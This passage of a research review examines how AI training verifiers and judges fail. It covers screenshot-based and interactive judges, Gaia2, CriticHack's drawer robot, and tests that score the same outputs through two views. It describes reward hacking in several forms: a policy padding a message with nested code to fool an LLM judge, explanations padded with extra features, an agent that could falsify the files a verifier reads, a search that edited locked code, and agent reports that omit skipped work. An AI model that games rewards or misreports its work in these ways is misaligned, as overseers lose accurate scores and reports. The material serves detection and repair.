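These percentages imply that about 125 of the 361 runs failed. FullTrajEval accepted roughly 30 of those failures, and VAGEN accepted roughly 14. Here, unlike in the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, access to the machine went with fewer wrong acceptances as well as fewer wrong rejections.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the agent and the model behind all three judges, so the judges might have shared some of the agent's blind spots. That probably doesn't explain VAGEN's result, because it was 93.4% accurate on runs by a different, weaker agent. The reliability of a judge's acceptance also depends on the agent. The weaker agent succeeded less often, so a larger share of the runs that each judge accepted were failures, about one in four for FullTrajEval.

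### What the extra accuracy costs

With GPT-5.5, Shi and colleagues' verifier used a median of 14,900 tokens per run, about five times as many as a judgement from screenshots. The mean was 59,500 because some inspections ran very long. VAGEN took about 17 steps per verdict and produced around 1,200 tokens of output, compared with 25 steps and 1,900 tokens for ProRe. VAGEN also processed fewer images than ZeroGUI.

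The benefit depends on the model's skill. When Wang and colleagues ran VAGEN and ZeroGUI with the same 4-billion-parameter model, VAGEN agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 65.3% of runs and ZeroGUI on 71.5%. Shi and colleagues found that one model rejected many more real successes when it could explore only through the interface. They suggest that when the model couldn't find the evidence, it wrongly concluded that the task had failed.

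Training helped more than size. VeriCUA's trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached 82.0% agreement on OSWorld, about the same as GPT-5.4 (81.9%). Its inspections used less than half as many tokens as those of GPT-5.4 with worked examples. Without inspections, its agreement fell to 74.1%. The judge also did worse outside its training environment, with 77.5% on phone tasks and 62.8% on web tasks, but it still beat the other verifiers there.

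### Errors that remain with full access

The interactive verifier of Shi and colleagues made some mistakes because it didn't use its access. In one case, an agent played a video in full screen in VLC, as the user had asked. The verifier saw playback controls in the final screenshot and concluded, without checking further, that the video was still in a window. It could have settled the question by comparing the size of the window with the size of the screen, as the benchmark's script did.

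Other mistakes came from misunderstanding the task. One user asked for Chrome to warn them about harmful websites. The verifier correctly read that Standard protection was on and accepted the run, but the benchmark required Enhanced protection. The request didn't mention either level, so the verifier's interpretation was arguably as good as the benchmark's. The verifier failed more clearly when a user wanted a picture mirrored. It found the flip in the image editor's undo history and accepted the run, although a save dialog was still open and the agent had not saved the result.

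Scripts can also test for the wrong thing. One user asked for the Solarized Dark colour scheme in the terminal. The verifier rejected the run because the colours didn't match that scheme, but the script accepted any permanent dark theme. Shi and colleagues count this as the verifier's error, though a user who cared about the scheme would probably think the rejection was correct.

Access also matters little if the verifier rarely uses it. Wang and colleagues recorded VeriCUA's decisions while it supplied the rewards for training an agent. It attempted an inspection in only 4.3% of cases, so nearly all the rewards were based on the agent's action history and recent screenshots. Its verdicts agreed with the scripts 81.4% of the time, and its false-negative rate was 4.6%. Even allowing for the few unresolved verdicts, at least 13 in every 100 must have accepted a failure, so most of its errors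 were the kind that a policy could exploit.

### An exploit that training discovered

The errors described so far are all verifier mistakes. They show where a policy could gain undeserved reward, but not that any policy learned to do so. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report a policy that did learn an exploit during training.

Gaia2 is a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone, with apps such as messages, calendars and shopping. The agent works through tool calls instead of screenshots. The software labels each tool as read or write, depending on whether it changes anything, and logs every call. To grade a run, the verifier compares the agent's write actions with a list that human annotators prepared. The agent must use the same write tools, each the same number of times, and actions that depend on one another must come in the right order. Details such as an email's identifier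 must match exactly. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent.

On 450 hand-labelled runs, this verifier matched the labels 98% of the time. A language model that received all the actions and criteria at once matched them 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

Froger and colleagues then used an early version of the verifier as a training reward. On search tasks, such as finding the contact with whom the user has the most events, the only write action is the message that gives the answer, so the exact checks had little to test and the score depended mainly on the language model judge. The agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex code. In the published example, the message starts with a sentence promising a result, then continues into long, nested conditions and never names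 anyone. The judge accepted this message because, according to Froger and colleagues, the code overwhelmed it.

The judge received the message intact, and a careful reader would have rejected it immediately, so the evaluator was at fault, not the intermediary. But the exploit appeared in the one part of the log where the policy could write any text. The team added a second language model check that assesses a message's style regardless of the task. They report that this stopped the behaviour and prevented further reward hacking. They don't report how often the exploit occurred or how long they trained after adding the check.

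The 98% agreement doesn't measure resistance to such exploits, because the labelled runs came from existing models, not from a policy trained against the verifier. Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier by altering correct runs in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, but they note that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated.

There is less evidence that agents learn to exploit screen-based verifiers. Three projects used their verifiers as training rewards, and in each the agent did about as well as or better than agents trained with the alternatives. Training with VAGEN's rewards raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%, while training with ProRe's rewards raised it to 30.5%. An agent trained with Shi and colleagues' verifier reached 34.0%, compared with 34.9% when trained with the benchmark's own scripts. Training with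 VeriCUA's rewards raised the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts from 43.9% to 47.1%.

Scripts measured these gains, so the gains reflect more than higher verifier scores. But they don't rule out exploitation, because real and apparent success can rise together, as they did in the earlier example with a KL penalty. To detect exploitation, a team would have to track how the share of accepted runs that were failures changed during training.

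### The limits of reading the state directly

Reading a file or database avoids the information loss that comes with judging from the screen, but it can't show whether some goals were met. A program can confirm that an agent sent an email to the right address, but deciding whether the email politely declines an invitation takes judgement, so Gaia2 still needs a language model. In other cases, the verifier may not have access to the evidence. Cui and colleagues had no command line on phones and had to inspect everything through the interface. When an agent buys a book, the seller's records are on the seller's computers, so the verifier has to rely on the order page.

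A direct check also covers only what its author anticipated. In one task that Cui and colleagues describe, a user asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. In another task, the agent correctly identified a photograph of Mount Hua and named the file "Mount Huashan", which was not among the accepted names. Gaia2's verifier would fail an agent that sent the right message through the wrong one of two messaging apps.

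These errors reject good work, but the same narrow checks can also pass bad work. A check that an order exists would pass an agent that placed it twice. Requiring exactly one order would catch the duplicate but not, for example, a change to the delivery address on the user's account. Gaia2 addresses this by comparing all the agent's write actions with the expected ones, so an unrequested purchase fails the run. This works because the simulation logs every change and annotators have listed the correct actions for each task, but an ordinary desktop has no such log or list.

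State checks also have intermediaries. In the VLC example, the verifier tried to close the player and restart it to see whether the controls stayed hidden, but its clicks missed the close button, so it relied on a line in the configuration file instead. That line is better evidence than the screenshot, but the verifier still has to infer from it what VLC will do when it next starts. An agent that learned which line the verifier reads could write that line without making the feature work.

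A more serious risk is that the verifier often runs its commands on the machine the agent has just used. An agent with enough access could alter the files, logs or programs that supply the evidence. The three projects measured accuracy on runs by ordinary agents, so their results don't show how accurate the verifiers would be if an agent falsified evidence. Records that the agent can't write to, such as a log kept on a separate machine, would be harder to falsify.

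### Approving actions from what an interface displays

Like a judge that sees only screenshots, people who supervise agents often click to approve after seeing just a window, a proposed action or a short description. Cui and colleagues say that even human evaluators find some tasks hard to judge from the screen alone, but they don't measure how often people err. Conclusions about human approval are therefore mostly inferences from the structure of the problem and the errors of automatic judges.

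Approving an action in advance is different from confirming its effect. In the Do Not Disturb run, a person asked to approve a click on the switch would have been right to agree, but the click didn't work, and nothing on the next screen showed that it had failed. If the person had then been asked whether the task was complete, they would have had only the desktop and the agent's claim to judge by.

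An accurate display can also be insufficient. In one task from the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, a user had drafted a reminder to students who hadn't paid their tuition, and asked the agent to add the recipients. The final screenshot showed the four correct addresses, but nobody could tell from the email window that they were correct, because the list of unpaid students was in a spreadsheet. The interactive verifier opened the spreadsheet and checked the addresses against it. A person who clicks "approve" after reading only the email can confirm only that the addresses look plausible.

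In such cases, the person needs evidence from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the saved setting, the spreadsheet next to the list of recipients, or a log of every change since the task began. The agent's description is a poor substitute because agents' final reports often don't mention skipped work.

Mistaken approvals matter more when a team uses approvals as training rewards. A mistaken approval otherwise affects one task, but training on approvals reinforces whatever behaviour produces a convincing screen.

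## How can the transformation be tested and repaired?

A team can't tell from a rising score whether its policy is getting better or only producing better-looking views. Luo and colleagues could tell the difference in *CriticHack* because they trained robot policies in a simulator that recorded where every object ended up. The reward came from Robometer, a trained model that had no access to this record. Robometer uses eight camera frames of an attempt and a written instruction to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded.

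### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure if the attempt failed and the upper drawer moved out more than 20 mm further. The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

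Each training run used 5,040 attempts. Comparison runs used the same policy and training method but took the reward from the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives changes in percentage points on 512 fixed test cases.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
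| Simulator's record of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes. Only the reward differed between the conditions, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the extra failures.

Luo and colleagues then moved the trained policies to a physical robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, and ran 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the policies trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%. The two trained groups differed by 14 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the effect carried over to the robot, but its size there is uncertain.

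The camera frames show which drawer is open, so the fault lies in the evaluator. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by scoring the same frames with different instructions. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer still gave a higher average score to attempts that had opened the middle one (0.75 against 0.60). When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to almost zero. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which object the instruction names.

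### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, a team would normally test whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Robometer scored 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts.

Of the 424 failures in that test, 72 were wrong-object failures. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily marked those down. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

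(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Robometer was barely better than chance at ranking a success above a wrong-object failure. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would have been about 0.76.

The success rate, which a team would watch during training, rose. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. As in the earlier example with a KL penalty, successes and wrong-object failures both became more common, while low-scoring outcomes became less common.

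The success rate can eventually reveal the problem, but only after the policy's behavior has become much worse. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, and training concentrated on the patterns with the highest scores. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

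### A check before training

Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only attempts by the initial policy:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test cases.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

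The rule follows from the KL-regularised optimum, in which a small amount of training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the average of its alternatives. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the check compares its score of 0.61 with the others' average of 0.32 and flags Robometer. The check requires 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video.

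Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a task where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the target and stacking the decoy. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. They committed to a prediction for each arrangement before training on it.

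| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No rise | 18% | 0% |

Swapping the two cubes reversed the result, even though the reward model and the initial policy stayed the same. Training on the simulator's record of target stacks removed the decoy stacks in the first arrangement too.

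The check made correct predictions in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and seven of those predictions were made before training. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and applying the check takes judgement. In the arrangement with both decoy colours, applying it to each colour separately would have given the wrong answer for the near-red decoy. Luo and colleagues got the right answer by reasoning that the policy would make one choice of position for both colours. A team working on an unfamiliar task could easily misjudge which outcomes compete.

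The check also can't flag an exploit that the initial policy never produces. If none of 512 SVG files declares a tiny image, the check has no such file to score. Someone also has to suspect a failure before labelling it.

Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to find bugs, covers some of this gap. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers before any training. The faults it targets include code checkers running only the visible tests or accepting printed text as evidence that a program works. Fuzzing can find errors that no policy has triggered yet, but it doesn't show whether a policy would learn to trigger them during training.

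If the check flags a reward model, training more gently isn't enough. In a study that started from a different initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training and by 3.8 points at the end.

### Putting the other objects back

The repair in *CriticHack* changes the frames given to Robometer. After each attempt, for each of the eight frames, the simulator restores the scene, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and redraws the frame. The robot and the named object stay where they were in the original frame. If the instruction names the middle drawer but the robot opened the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

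The table shows Robometer's average scores for the same attempts by the initial drawer policy, before and after this change.

| Attempts | Original frames | Frames with other objects put back |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Wrong-object failures | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Wrong-object failures now score below the average, so the check predicts that they won't grow. The training results agreed with this prediction. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as when the simulator's record was the reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Those trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so a change in the set-up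 could explain part of the difference.

Re-rendering the frames might itself have changed Robometer's scores, so Luo and colleagues also ran controls in which they trained on frames re-rendered without moving anything back. Re-rendering alone did not help. On the stacking task, the initial policy stacked the decoy in 26 of 128 attempts, and the policies from the three control runs did so in between 47 and 91. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512.

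Two simpler repairs also failed. One gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm. But 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training on this rule cut successes to 25. The other repair subtracted each attempt's score under an instruction naming the wrong drawer from its score under the real instruction. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes because Robometer hardly distinguished between the drawers.

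To put objects back, the pipeline must know which objects the instruction names, where everything started and the full state at each frame, and it must be able to draw a scene that never existed. A simulator provides all this but a camera pointed at a real robot does not, which is why the policies used on the physical robot were trained in simulation. An instruction such as "tidy the desk" doesn't make clear which objects to put back. If the robot has to move an obstacle first, putting the obstacle back could produce an image in which the robot's arm passes through it, and nobody knows how a reward model would score that.

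The repair also discards information about side effects. A robot that opens both drawers gets the same reward as one that opens only the middle drawer. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, rose by 4.7 percentage points under the repaired reward and by 5.0 under the simulator's record, which also ignores that drawer. If opening another drawer is harmful, the pipeline needs a separate penalty for it.

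A team that can get reliable labels can instead train a classifier for its task. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 labelled drawer attempts and used its estimate of success as the reward. Starting from a different initial policy, training with this reward raised success by 15.8 points and slightly reduced wrong-object failures, while training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two scores worked no better than using the classifier alone. The classifier applies only to this task, whereas Robometer can score many tasks.

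### Training against verifiers with known faults

*CriticHack* sorts attempts into three outcomes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calculates the exact quality of every rollout during training. In its task, rules allow or block requests to a computer system, and a language model explains a decision by citing the features of the request that led to it. There are ten features and only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and list every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

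The exact score combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites:

score = 2PR/(P + R)

There are also small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision, and an explanation cites those three and five irrelevant ones. Then P is 3/8, R is 1 and the score is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give the same explanation full marks.

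Arunkumar and colleagues built seven faulty verifiers, each with one step of the scoring corrupted, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every rollout but was not used for training in these runs. Before training, the model's exact score was 0.731. The table shows five of the faults. It also shows how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher in a test before training, counting a tie as half. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

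| Verifier used in training | Preferred the worse explanation | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |

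When trained against the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the number of features it cited rose from about five out of ten to nearly nine. The verifier gave that model 0.940 on new cases, although the exact score had fallen to 0.667.

The amount of information an intermediary discards is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The verifier that checked only the decision discarded all the reasoning, yet the model did not learn to pad its answers. Nearly every answer already stated the right decision and earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no score differences to learn from. Merging related features also discards information, but the results stayed close to those of exact training because merging seldom changed which of two explanations scored higher.

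Testing how often a verifier prefers the worse explanation requires no policy model and can show which faults deserve attention. The test had found few errors in a language-model judge's rankings, but the researchers wrongly expected the policy to exploit the judge because it gave generous scores early in training. In a single run, the final exact score was 0.865, about the same as with the exact verifier.

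The size of the damage was much less predictable than its direction. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software and several other changes. Each time, the model did worse than one trained on the exact score, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. They tested several explanations, including the precision of the model's weights and the length of its initial training, and none accounted for the smaller gap.

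With an exact score for every rollout, researchers can see when the training score stops tracking true quality, which behaviour changed at that moment, and how much harm one fault did. They can't learn how often such faults occur in practice, because they chose the faults themselves. Exact scoring also requires a task small enough to enumerate, which rules out most web pages, drawings and desktop tasks.

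### Scoring the same rollouts through two views

Without an exact score, a team can score the same rollouts through two views and compare the results. Suppose a policy writes code for charts, and the training pipeline shrinks each chart before a judge scores it. The team saves four charts from the start of training and four from the end, and has the same judge also score all eight at full size. The numbers in this table are invented.

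| Task | Start, shrunken | Start, full size | End, shrunken | End, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At the start, full-size charts score 0.1 lower on every task, perhaps because small flaws are easier to see. That constant difference is harmless. By the end, the average gap grows to 0.4, and all the growth comes from tasks B and D. The average at full size still rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so someone looking only at that column would see an improvement. Using the same rollouts matters because two samples of charts could differ in quality by chance.

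In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the puzzles in which models listed labels instead of stating a rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and says which go east. They checked every answer against the original puzzle and against a copy with the trains and cars renamed. "Trains with a red car go east" passes both checks, but "train0 goes east" fails on the renamed copy. The test also caught GPT-5 answers that looked like general rules but actually listed particular cars.

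They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. When the reward came from the original puzzles, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one run per condition and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a second view can both detect an exploit and remove the incentive for it.

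A gap between the scores for two views doesn't show what caused it. The judge might simply be worse at reading large images, so a person should inspect the outputs with the largest gaps. The absence of a gap is even weaker evidence, because both views may lose the same information. For example, a web page with a broken button would score equally well in screenshots of two different sizes, because neither shows whether the button works.

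### Matching the repair to the failure

| Problem | Repair | Cost | How the repair can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy controls a setting | Fix the setting outside the policy's output | The policy can't adapt the setting to the task | The software doesn't enforce the restriction |
| The view loses an important difference | Add a view that keeps it | More computation, and a new scoring scale | The evaluator doesn't use the new evidence properly |
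| The intermediary creates an artefact | Score through a second or randomised view | More scoring, and more good work rejected | The views share the fault, or the exploit still wins on average |
| Nobody knows what the view misses | Keep an independent measurement out of training | Labels or expert time | The measurement is faulty, or the team starts selecting models by it |

The easiest repair is usually to fix a setting so the policy can't change it. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues could render every SVG at the size of the original picture, regardless of its viewBox. When a policy draws from a written description, there is no original picture, so the designers must choose a size. One size may not suit both a banner and an icon.

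The software also has to enforce any restriction that the instructions state. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a program for deciding which parts of another model's stored context to keep. In two runs, the program lost the step that cut its selection down to the permitted size. The evaluator didn't check the size, so these runs matched the score for keeping everything. In a later run, the search changed code that the team had marked as locked, because the tool didn't enforce the lock. This was a search over programs, not reinforcement learning, but a policy that can write to its own configuration could also bypass restrictions that the software doesn't enforce.

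Adding a view takes more time. *CogEvol* uses a probe to operate the controls that screenshots can't test, and rendering and scoring the outputs took most of its training time. Each change to the reward also changed the scale of the scores, so *CogEvol* had to rescore all its earlier models before comparing them. A better view helps only if the evaluator can use it. Robometer, for example, already had frames that showed which drawer was open but didn't make use of them.

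With two views, the way a pipeline combines the scores can determine whether an exploit beats honest work. Suppose honest work scores 0.6 in both views, while an artefact gives an exploit 1.0 in one and 0.3 in the other. The exploit wins if the reward is the average (0.65) and loses if it is the lower score (0.3). But using the lower score also rejects more correct answers. If two checkers each reject 10% of correct answers independently, requiring both to accept rejects 19%. Randomised views have the weakness described earlier, that training averages over them. Renaming works well on the train puzzles because a genuine rule passes under any names, while a list of particular trains fails under almost all new ones.

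Of these repairs, only an independent measurement can reveal a problem nobody suspected, because the training record alone can't show which accepted answers are wrong. If 1% of accepted outputs are exploits, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, though whoever checks the sample must be able to recognise it. Moya and colleagues used their checks in training to correct their digit-replacement model, which raised accuracy to 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. A team that does this needs other checks for its final test.

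Independent measurements can be wrong too. An early bug in the evaluation software for *CogEvol* sent the model a general template instead of the user's topic. With the bug, two training runs seemed to have added 11.6 points, but the real gain was 4.8. Averages can also hide a fault. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest combined score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything raised its recall. Its precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest.

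A measurement can also become less reliable when a team uses it to choose between models, because each choice favours models that happen to do well on it, including those that exploit its mistakes. Luo and colleagues avoided this by deciding in advance to report each policy as it stood at the end of training, regardless of how earlier checkpoints performed.
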